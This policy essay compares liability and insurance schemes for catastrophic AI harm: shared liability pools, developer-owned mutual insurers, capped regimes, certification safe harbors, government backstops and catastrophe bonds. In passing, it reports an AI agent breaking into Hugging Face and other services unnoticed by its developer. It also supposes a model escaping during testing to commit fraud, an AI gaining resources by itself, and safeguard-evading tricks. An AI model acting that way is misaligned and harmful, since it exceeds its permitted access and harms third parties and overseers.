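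Developers would be tempted to break any such agreement. In the example, a developer that promised the precaution and secretly skipped it would save $1 billion and lose only $0.5 billion in expected damages. The agreement would therefore last only if developers could check that the others had taken the precaution.

### Whether rivals could see enough

Developers sometimes miss what their own systems are doing. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realize it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that the agent had breached several other public services. The stolen data were fairly harmless. A rival developer could hardly have noticed a problem that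 OpenAI's own staff had missed.

Outsiders also have little information about a developer's safety before an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI labs are not open enough about their safety measures, testing and governance. Rivals know more than the public because they build similar systems and hire one another's staff. They might guess that a competitor had tested a model for only two weeks, but they would need access to the competitor's records and unreleased models to know whether it had spent $1 billion on a precaution and whether the precaution worked.

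Giving one another that access would expose developers' trade secrets, which is less of a problem for the nuclear operators that inspect one another's plants. Even with those inspections, the nuclear industry needed the regulator to fix the problems at the Peach Bottom plant. Employers in New York's group trusts also seem to have done little to monitor one another, despite being jointly liable.

Independent auditors could inspect developers without passing secrets to rivals. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes giving a similar job to an insurer that the developers own. Either would probably work better than having rivals watch one another, but liability would then only motivate the inspections, and the auditor or insurer would have to carry them out.

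Sharing liability would also change how developers behave in court. The people best able to testify that a developer had been careless would work for its rivals, each of which stood to lose $37.5 billion if the court agreed. The responsible developer, with only $50 billion, would lose the same amount whether the damages came to $100 billion or $200 billion, so it would have little reason to argue for the lower figure. Its rivals would therefore need a right to take part in the case, and victims would need a way to get evidence without relying on developers' goodwill.

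### Safety agreements and antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing as automatically illegal, but judge most other cooperation under the rule of reason, weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive this test, but suggests that the law creating the pool include an antitrust exemption to remove doubt.

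On September 18, 2026, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement. They rely almost entirely on public statements, including an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, so proving that the concerns are sincere would not defeat the case.

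The rule of reason may not protect safety agreements as well as Friedman expects. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. One expert doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). In that case, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous work.

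Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted government guidance. One suggested that developers ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department would challenge a plan. Another thought an organization that sets safety standards could work under existing law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are already revising their advice on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

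FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called their request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Members of Congress have tried something narrower, a limited antitrust exemption. Senators secured one in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but in Stan's account of the lawsuit in September, the plaintiffs point out that Congress had enacted none. An amendment by Representative Bob Latta (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*) would have exempted coordinated delays as well as information exchanges,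 if their only purpose was to reduce certain AI security risks.

Latta and three other members then introduced a separate bill on July 23, 2026. According to a one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could share information and assistance about threats such as adversaries stealing or weaponizing American models. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before acting together, and would bear the burden of proof. Price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal.

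That bill would not clearly protect an agreement among developers to spend $1 billion each on preventing accidents, because it concerns attacks by adversaries. Friedman's law would need its own antitrust exemption, or developers would have to limit themselves to agreements with less legal risk. A law that ordered developers to pay for one another's disasters would not itself create an antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal. Sharing a safety tool or hiring a common auditor should be much easier to defend than delaying a product. But the most valuable precaution might be a delay, and officials are most wary of exempting delays.

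### Katrina, Covid and the developers' money

Friedman's two examples of how large a catastrophe might be are Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the Covid pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The table shows what four large developers could pay fairly quickly, using cash for the companies that rely on investors and a year's profit for the two that rely on advertising.

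| Company | Available money | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $210 billion | Cash after its share sale |
| Alphabet | $100 billion | Profit in 2024 |
| Meta | $62 billion | Profit in 2024 |
| SpaceX | $51 billion | Cash in September 2026 |
| Total | $423 billion | |

These figures are rough, and Anthropic had $70 billion in computing and other commitments due within a year. But the pool could cover a disaster the size of Katrina. If OpenAI caused one and could pay only $25 billion, the other four developers would owe the remaining $100 billion, less than a quarter of the total in the table.

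A disaster on the scale of Covid would overwhelm them. The whole $423 billion would cover 2.6% of Covid's $16 trillion cost. Selling Anthropic and OpenAI at their December valuations would raise another $2.65 trillion, or 17%, if buyers could be found after such a disaster. Courts would probably not award the full $16 trillion, because much of the cost was lost income. But even a tenth of it would be nearly four times the four companies' available funds.

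A pool may be unnecessary for smaller losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses whether developers could pay about $20 billion, which insurers could feasibly cover fully or almost fully. Each of the four companies in the table could pay that alone. Shared liability would therefore help most with losses that one developer could not pay but the industry could, roughly from the tens of billions to a few hundred billion dollars. It would also help when a developer with little money causes a smaller loss.

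The same limit applies to safety incentives. In Shavell's model, the five developers in the example, acting together, would treat the worst disaster as costing no more than their combined $250 billion. That is a large improvement for a $200 billion disaster, because they would count its full cost, but they would still count only one sixty-fourth of the cost of a $16 trillion disaster.

The formula could also assign shares to companies that cannot pay them. Suppose xAI caused the $200 billion disaster and SpaceX could pay $50 billion of it. If Google and Meta took half of the remaining $150 billion, and Anthropic and OpenAI divided the other half according to their revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would owe $47 billion and OpenAI $28 billion. OpenAI already spends far more than it takes in, so its share might bankrupt it even though it had nothing to do with the disaster.

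A law would have to specify who pays a bankrupt member's share. If the remaining developers paid it, as members of New York's group trusts had to, one developer's failure could cause others to fail. If nobody paid it, as with nuclear operators, the victims would lose that part of their compensation.

### After the pool has paid once

Even if everyone paid, the pool could cover much less afterward. In the five-developer example, the four remaining developers would have $12.5 billion each. If one of them then caused another $200 billion disaster, the four together could pay only $50 billion, a quarter of what victims were owed.

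The first disaster would also remove most of the incentive that the pool had given the survivors to prevent that second disaster, just when the public had learned how dangerous the technology was. The $1 billion precaution would now save a developer acting alone $0.125 billion, down from $0.5 billion. Even if all four agreed to take it, each would save only $0.5 billion, less than the precaution costs, so they would no longer gain by signing.

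The first disaster would probably also lower the value of the surviving developers. If it cut each one's assets from $50 billion to $30 billion before they had to pay, together they could cover only $120 billion of the $150 billion they owed. The victims would receive 85% of their damages, and all five developers would be bankrupt.

If each of the four surviving developers paid at most $5 billion a year, they could use profits instead of selling assets, but they would need seven and a half years to pay $150 billion. Victims could have the money sooner if someone lent it to the pool, but lenders would want to know that the developers' profits would last that long.

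### Developers outside the pool

A developer that expected a rival to fail would have a strong reason to leave the pool beforehand, as some of New York's sounder trusts considered doing. If one of the five left before a disaster at another developer, the remaining three would owe $50 billion each, which is everything they have.

Guaranty funds stop insurers from leaving to avoid charges. An insurer that gives up its license must still pay charges for insolvencies that happened while it was a member, even if the fund bills it later, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2022). That rule would be too weak for AI, because a model can cause harm years after its release. A developer could leave the pool after a rival released a dangerous model but before the disaster, and owe nothing. A safer rule would make each developer liable for every model that any member released while that developer belonged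 to the pool.

An American law could require foreign developers to join the pool before selling their models in the United States, but a company with no American customers or assets could ignore it. Foreign models are not far behind American ones. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that the American lead had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. He attributed this partly to distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one.

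Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones. Just Security cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that they trailed by 4–7 months in hacking ability in mid-2026, down from 6–10 months in 2025. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its safeguards. So if a pool member released a model that could help attack a power grid, within a year anyone might be able to get a similar model from a developer outside the pool. An attacker would then have little reason to prefer the member's model.

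Friedman's formula would also work badly for open-weight developers, because a company that earns little from a model it cannot recall would owe only a small share of the liability. A small developer might not be able to pay even that.

The pool could cover harm from developers that never joined, as the oil funds do when nobody can find a ship's owner. In the example, if an outsider with no assets caused a $200 billion disaster, the five members would pay $40 billion each. The victims would be much better off, but the members would be paying for a company they could not inspect, collect fees from or expel. They would probably fight such a rule, and could fairly argue that it would reward developers for staying outside.

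## An insurer owned by the AI developers

Friedman's pool would collect no money until a developer failed. In September 2026, Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist proposed that frontier developers start paying earlier by forming a mutual insurer, which they would own. Besides paying claims, it would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and fund safety research.

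One argument for a mutual insurer is that courts are too slow and too poorly equipped to manage AI's risks. Most lawsuits end in a settlement that lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual would have a financial reason to investigate, because it would pay for the next accident.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist all have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents, according to Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Kvist is its chief executive and a co-founder, Dattani is another co-founder, and Trout was a consultant there, according to their *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. AIUC also promotes its own safety standard for AI agents, and Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $15 million. Wider use of insurance and standards would help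 AIUC's business, so Trout, Dattani and Kvist's claims about insurers are worth checking against other evidence.

### Capital, premiums, inspection and expulsion

A new insurer needs money before it has collected many premiums. Suppose five developers each want $2 billion of cover. If each pays in $400 million at the start, the mutual can pay one $2 billion claim. It could pay a second by demanding more money from its members, as shipowners' clubs do, or by buying reinsurance. Because a mutual has no outside shareholders, it can return spare money to its members or keep it as a reserve.

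*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) proposes basing premiums on how risky each developer is and how much business it does. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the maximum payout for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120–200 million a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's cash. A mutual should be cheaper because it does not need to make a profit.

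The mutual could copy the inspections of American Nuclear Insurers, which employs its own nuclear engineers and adjusts each plant's premium after they visit. Developers could also lend it engineers, as nuclear companies do. The mutual could refuse to cover a developer that rejected its safety standards and suspend a member that broke them.

Expelling a member would be legally harder. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law, but not when they organize a boycott, so the mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. The act covers only the business of insurance, which might not include a rule that delayed members' new models. Expulsion would also have little effect on a developer that could legally operate without insurance.

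### When insurers make companies safer

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Trout argues that an insurer's inspections and conditions can reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it if the company had too little reason to be careful without insurance. He thinks frontier developers have too little reason because they could be unable to pay the damages they owe, are racing one another and gain little from safety research that rivals can copy.

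Insurance does less to make companies careful when customers already punish carelessness. A company loses sales if its product injures buyers, but injured bystanders can't punish it that way. Trout therefore expects insurers to do the most good by preventing catastrophes that hurt people other than customers. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, appears to have reduced those accidents.

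Trout also finds that nearly all the best-known examples of insurers improving safety involve mutuals, whose members understand the industry and can put pressure on one another. Government compensation funds financed by a flat tax do worst.

Some of the historical evidence is weaker than Trout suggests. He credits insurers with helping to halve workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after workers' compensation laws clarified who was liable. But most states had passed those laws before 1921, and coal mining deaths rose after the laws took effect.

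Trout does not expect developers to buy enough cover voluntarily, so he compares two ways of requiring it.

| | Broad requirement, which Trout rejects | Narrow requirement, which Trout favors |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small, frequent losses | Named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure |
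| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Acceptable insurers | Any, including one that the developer owns | Highly rated insurers that do not belong to a single developer |

Under the broad requirement, several insurers would probably compete on price, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait for claims to learn what the risk was. An insurer selling a $2 billion catastrophe policy would have to study the danger beforehand, and it would have only a few customers to inspect.

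Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much larger than $500 million. He wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, regulators make insurance companies provide the cover together. Developers would probably pay more for that cover than for a mutual's, which would give them a reason to organize the mutual themselves.

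The narrow requirement excludes pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive cannot be a serious check on the company that controls it, and smaller developers could not use a rival's captive. But a captive's money would still help victims when the parent went bankrupt, if other creditors could not reach it. The case for excluding captives is therefore stronger on safety grounds than on compensation grounds.

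### What a $2 billion policy would change

In the earlier example, a developer with $50 billion could cause a $200 billion disaster. A $2 billion policy would raise its victims' compensation from $50 billion to $52 billion, or from 25% to 26% of their losses.

An accurate premium would not make the developer much more careful either. The $1 billion precaution cuts the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, so it would cut the insurer's expected payout from $40 million to $20 million. If the premium fell by the same $20 million, the developer's total saving would be $0.52 billion. That is less than the precaution's cost, so the developer would still skip it.

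The mutual could require the precaution as a condition of cover. If the law made cover compulsory, this requirement would be a much stronger incentive than a discount, because a developer that refused would have to stop operating. But the members would have to approve a rule that cost each of them $1 billion and saved each $0.52 billion.

They might approve it if a disaster at one developer would also hurt the others. Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to damage the whole industry. If all five members took the precaution, each would face a 1% lower chance of disaster at each of its four rivals. The rule would pay for itself if each disaster cost every other member at least $12 billion:

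4 rivals × 1% × $12 billion = $0.48 billion

That is about a quarter of each developer's $50 billion. Anthropic lost a fifth of its market value in two weeks without a disaster, so a loss that large is plausible. A member that expected the public to blame only the responsible developer would still vote against the rule.

Friedman's shared liability would give members a stronger reason to approve expensive precautions, because each would save $2 billion if all of them complied. The mutual would give them a way to check each other's compliance, which Friedman's plan lacks.

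### Layers above the mutual

In July 2026, AIUC published a plan for larger losses, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). It outlines layers of insurance for AI catastrophes but does not estimate the size of each layer. Its many coauthors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, although, according to the paper, being listed does not imply agreement with all of it.

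| Source of money | What the paper expects |
|---|---|
| Ordinary insurers | Cover the first losses; a disaster in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain them but not exceed what they could pay |
| The developers' mutual | Adds cover, with expertise from ordinary insurers but not most of its money |
| Investors, through catastrophe bonds | A small addition; such bonds supply about 0.5% of cyber insurance |
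| All developers, through shared liability | Pay what a bankrupt developer cannot |
| Government | Supplies most of the cover for the largest disasters |

Even a full stack would leave many losses unpaid, because liability insurance covers only what a court would make the developer pay. The paper puts the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which lost lives and property accounted for $56 billion. Most of the rest came from fearful consumers changing their behavior, and courts rarely award damages for such losses. According to the paper, an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, partly because insurers might suddenly withdraw coverage.

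*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes requiring developers to buy private insurance. An industry pool would cover frequent, smaller losses, and the government would reinsure catastrophes. This pool would be easier to price than one that covered catastrophes, but it would mostly cover losses that large developers can already pay.

### Pools modeled on shipowners' clubs

Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, proposes separate mutual pools for AI in finance, healthcare and human resources. Companies that sell AI systems and organizations that use them would both have to join above certain thresholds, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year for an organization that uses AI in hiring, or 100,000 credit applications a year for a company that sells AI to lenders.

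Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving fault. For example, someone unfairly rejected by a hiring system might receive a fixed sum based on the job. The pool would then try to recover the money from a member that had been careless or broken the pool's rules. Members with better safeguards would pay less, and the pool could suspend cover for those that fell below its standards.

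Like the shipowners' clubs, the pools would share large claims. If a faulty medical system caused $800 million of harm:

- the healthcare pool would pay the first $50 million
- all the pools would share the next $450 million
- outside reinsurers would pay the other $300 million

This would protect patients if the company that sold the system went bankrupt, but banks would help pay for accidents in hospitals they could not inspect. The plan also depends on finding reinsurers, and insurers now offer AI cover of at most $25–50 million per customer. The plan would suit harm from everyday uses of AI better than a $200 billion catastrophe.

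### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Insurers have no records of past AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from. Trout answers that nuclear insurers faced the same problem. By the 1970s they estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated one for every 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, that means an incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. According to Trout, the insurers' estimate had the right order of magnitude.

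That example shows that insurers can do better than official forecasts, but not that they can price every new danger. Trout reviewed past cases and found that insurers did fairly well with risks they had recognized and badly with those they had overlooked. They lost $32.5 billion on the September 11 attacks because they had not priced terrorism, and many then stopped covering it.

Governments can help by making insurers think through disasters in advance. The US Treasury asks insurers each year what imaginary terrorist attacks would cost them, according to an article in AI Frontiers. Most insurers in Treasury's terrorism insurance program have had to answer since 2017, and at least 90% do. In one of the 2026 scenarios, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia. A similar exercise for AI could ask developers and insurers to estimate the damage from a model that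 shut down a power grid, though it would be better for estimating the cost than the probability.

AI also changes faster than reactors do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of task an AI agent can finish alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. Claims often take a year or more to affect an insurer's prices, so the mutual would have to rely on frequent tests of current models. These tests are much cheaper than experiments on a working reactor, but they may miss the behavior that later causes a disaster.

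Trout discusses a sharper objection from the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that the pricing of AI cover will make developers safer. Insurers may be able to see how large a developer is but not how careful it is. Trout concedes that premiums would then do less to reward care, but argues that developers would still pay more as they deployed more AI. Insurers can also insist on particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use more than a password to log in.

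### One flaw and several claims

Five members are too few to spread risk well, and their disasters might not be independent. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on others, and developers use some of the same software. Suppose the mutual holds $2 billion, enough for one full claim. If each member has an independent 2% chance of a disaster, the chance of two or more claims is about 0.4%.

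Now suppose that half of each member's risk comes from a flaw that all five share. The mutual's expected payout stays about the same, but there is a 1% chance that all five will claim at once, for a total of $10 billion. The mutual could then pay only 20% of each claim. It could hardly collect the other $8 billion from its members, because they would all be facing lawsuits.

Trout accepts that pooling works badly for rare catastrophes. He supports the mutual because he expects it to try to prevent them, since it would have no other way to limit its losses. That argument is reasonable, but if a shared flaw caused a disaster anyway, victims would need money from outside the industry.

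Insurers that cover AI users have a related problem, because three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses that start in the underlying model, at least for now.

### Rivals as judges

The mutual could protect members' trade secrets by using permanent staff for inspections, instead of engineers on loan from rivals, and barring those staff from sharing what they learned. But the staff would work for a board that the rivals chose. Trout says no single member would control the board, though in a mutual with five members, any three could set rules that suited their own models.

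A mutual could also be too lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers choose the organizations that certify them, because those organizations lose nothing if they are wrong. It argues instead for compulsory insurance, noting that car insurers fund independent crash tests because they also pay for crashes. Unlike those certifiers, a mutual would have money at stake, but that money would belong to the companies it was judging.

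The liability rule would affect how strict the mutual's safety standards were. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by what others in its industry do. Trout points out that an insurer covering the whole industry may then prefer low standards, because a better safeguard would make every member that lacked it look careless. Under strict liability, a developer owes damages even if it was careful, so the insurer gains from any safeguard that prevents enough harm to justify its cost.

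Lawsuits could also make the incident reviews less useful. After some cyberattacks, insurers' lawyers have kept investigators' findings from the insured company so that nobody could use them as evidence of negligence. But open reviews are possible. Insurers pooled malpractice claims against anesthesiologists, and researchers used them to develop safety measures that reduced deaths and premiums.

An article in Lawfare proposes a self-regulatory organization under federal supervision, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. That organization would not pay victims, but the federal government could supervise a mutual in the same way. A developer expelled from the mutual could then appeal to the federal supervisor instead of its competitors, which would be essential if losing its insurance meant closing down.

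### Whether developers would join

The price would probably not deter developers from joining the mutual. Suppose four members are careful, with expected claims of $20 million each, and a fifth is careless, with expected claims of $40 million. If the mutual charged everyone the same, each would pay $24 million. The careful members would each overpay by $4 million, which is trivial for companies of this size. They would be more reluctant to open their records to inspectors and let rivals write their safety rules than to pay the extra money.

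Rich developers also have little need for the cover. Google can insure itself, and $2 billion is about 1% of Anthropic's cash. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money for claims and has discussed forming a captive. A captive would let OpenAI keep control of its own safety decisions.

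British shipowners formed a mutual without being legally required to insure. Afroze traces the first club, formed in 1855, to an 1854 act that made owners liable for more kinds of harm, which ordinary insurers did not want to cover. A strict liability law could give AI developers a similar push, but the shipowners were numerous and needed the protection, whereas the richest AI developers might accept the new liability and insure themselves. A voluntary mutual could therefore end up with only the developers that most needed help, while a law that required insurance and did not accept captives would bring in the rest.

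By early December 2026, no frontier developer appeared to have announced plans to join a mutual. A week before Dattani, Trout and Kvist published their proposal, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026), but this cooperation did not include a shared fund for victims.

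## A capped regime for AI with government or investors above it

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) makes the proposal closest to workers' compensation. Unlike a mutual insurer, this proposal would change what developers owe their victims. Developers would have to pay for certain disasters even if they had been careful, but only up to a limit. Trout took the idea from the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear reactors.

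### Surer liability up to a limit

Trout's rules would cover only "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law could define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Four rules would then apply:

- The developer would be strictly liable. It could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the event or had failed to limit the losses.
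- Only the developer would be liable, so victims could not sue a business that had used its model.
- The law would cap what the developer owed.
- The developer would have to carry insurance.

Trout's second rule would stop AI victims from suing anyone except the developer, whereas workers' compensation stopped workers from suing their employer. Lawsuits would be simpler, and insurers could offer the developer more coverage because they would not also be covering its customers for the same disaster. But if the developer went bankrupt, victims could not sue a solvent company that had used the model carelessly. Victims of a nuclear accident can also claim from only one company, but the other operators' money backs it.

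Trout argues that a cap need not encourage carelessness. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, so a cap set well above what it could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake than before. Insurance would also correct overconfidence. The developers that get ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and their premiums would be based on an insurer's estimate of the risk instead of their own.

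Both parts of that reply are now harder to satisfy. Trout suggested that raising a cap far above about $200 billion would not make developers more careful. By December 2026 Anthropic had about that much in cash, so a $200 billion cap would no longer be well above what the richest developers could pay. Insurers now offer far less than the $2 billion minimum Trout later proposed, which is itself only 1% of a $200 billion cap. Victims would depend on the developer's own assets for the rest.

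### Protection in return for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers without requiring them to compensate anyone. A government commission would license private organizations to set safety standards, and developers that chose to join would accept yearly audits from one of these organizations. In return, nobody could sue them in tort over harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

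The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as online fraud by a system that escaped during testing. A developer would also lose protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. If the commission found a private certifier negligent, it could cancel the certifier's license, and every developer the certifier had approved would lose protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid lenient certifiers.

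Ball compares AI to telephones and electricity. A power company may owe damages if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer commits a crime with its electricity. Ball also argues that courts are slow, unpredictable and expensive. Only about half the money from American tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% in the federal program for people injured by vaccines.

A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for customers who make them, which weakens the telephone comparison. Ball lists such monitoring among the safeguards a governance system should encourage. Ball's plan also lacks a public fund like the one the vaccine program uses to pay injured people. If a criminal used a certified model to cause a $200 billion blackout, the victims could claim only from the criminal. Under ordinary law, they might collect the developer's $50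 billion if they proved negligence.

Ball suggests a narrower version that would help with this. Full protection could apply only to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. For larger incidents, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise, or lawmakers could remove the protection entirely.

Several states have taken up the idea. Connecticut will license up to five verifiers in a pilot starting in July 2027, according to a CSIS paper paid for by Fathom, the nonprofit where Ball was a fellow. Connecticut courts will be able to count verification as evidence in a developer's favor. Under an Ohio bill, victims would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, lies to the verifier or concealed risks.

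Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that developers would shop for a lenient verifier, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that no one supervised the rating agencies, but states would license the verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check.

Other lawmakers want developers to face more liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for companies that make or use advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models.

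### Public money above the industry's

Stetler proposes federal reinsurance above compulsory insurance and an industry pool for smaller losses, drawing on existing programs for terrorism, floods and crops. Safety would depend on the conditions insurers set and the rules on which developers qualify for federal reinsurance. Rival developers would have less reason to watch one another than under Friedman's plan, because the industry pool would not cover catastrophes.

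*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) proposes a scheme like the Price-Anderson Act for AI products more generally, with its own pricing model and oversight. Henson's examples include self-driving cars and software that assesses medical risks. These would mostly cause separate accidents that private insurers can learn from, so the case for public money is weaker than for a single enormous disaster.

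Gregory Allen's CSIS paper proposes a federal backstop that would pay only after the industry's own money ran out. Each developer would keep part of the risk as the first layer, and all developers would fund the second through charges after a disaster. Drawing on Trout and colleagues, Allen puts the first layer at roughly $500 million and the second in the low tens of billions. Both amounts are close to the nuclear figures, so they are better read as a model of the structure than as an estimate of how much coverage AI needs.

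Allen wants Congress to prepare the backstop but delay it until the government has collected data on AI incidents. The law would also have to specify in advance which failures qualify, how large the losses must be and which official decides. Unclear wording can hold up payment for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024.

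According to Allen, the backstop would cost the government nothing if private insurance were sufficient. But even an unused promise of public money would subsidize developers, as it did nuclear operators.

After an attack, the federal terrorism insurance program recovers some of the money it spends. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains that insurers first pay a deductible set as a percentage of their premiums. Above a threshold, the government pays most of the remaining losses. If total insured losses stay below a limit set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through a surcharge on commercial insurance. Businesses unconnected to the attack therefore repay the government when losses are smaller, while taxpayers may bear the largest losses.

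Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. They still favor a backstop for AI, because a government could never credibly promise to leave the victims of a disaster without help. If it agreed in advance to pay, it could at least demand premiums and safety measures in return.

### Fees based on experts' estimates

Trout's other 2024 proposal would remove private insurers for the largest risks. Developers training models above a computing threshold would have to join a government indemnity program. They would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would take over the damages they owe.

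An agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do and survey experts on how likely it was. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the survey would use Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honest answers. To discourage developers from understating their own risks, the government could ignore each developer's answers when setting its fee. Developers caught coordinating their answers would pay heavy fines.

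Nuclear operators used to pay the government a fee based only on a reactor's maximum power, so they could not lower it by running the reactor more safely. Trout criticizes that design but recommends a fee that depends on effective compute, which is the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are. One sample survey question is how likely a disaster is from a model trained with a given amount of compute. As with Friedman's formula, a developer's precautions would not change the result. To reward care, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards, which outside experts may know little about.

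Trout would spend the fees on safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would add more when many developers supported the same one. Under the formula, called quadratic financing, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

four developers give $1 million each: (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million

one developer gives $4 million: (2)² = $4 million

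The government adds $12 million in the first case and nothing in the second. This would help pay for research that rivals can copy. But money spent on research would not be available to victims, who would depend on the government's finances after the disaster. If a catastrophe were too large for any government to pay for, the fee would discourage risk but not compensate victims.

### Selling the risk to investors

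Investors already cover some hurricane and earthquake losses by buying catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe happened, some or all of the money would go toward compensation and the investors would lose it. Since the money would already be set aside, the developer's bankruptcy would not reduce it.

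Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand another four to six times that amount for taking an unfamiliar risk:

2% + (4 × 2%) = 10% a year

2% + (6 × 2%) = 14% a year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide about $350–500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only 2.5% of a $200 billion disaster. The cover would also cost five to seven times the expected loss.

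The choice of trigger, the condition that releases the money, would determine how soon victims could be helped.

| Trigger | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Accurate | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining resources above a set amount by itself | Fast | Hard to define an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | No dispute over whose model was responsible | Developers share the cost of one another's failures |

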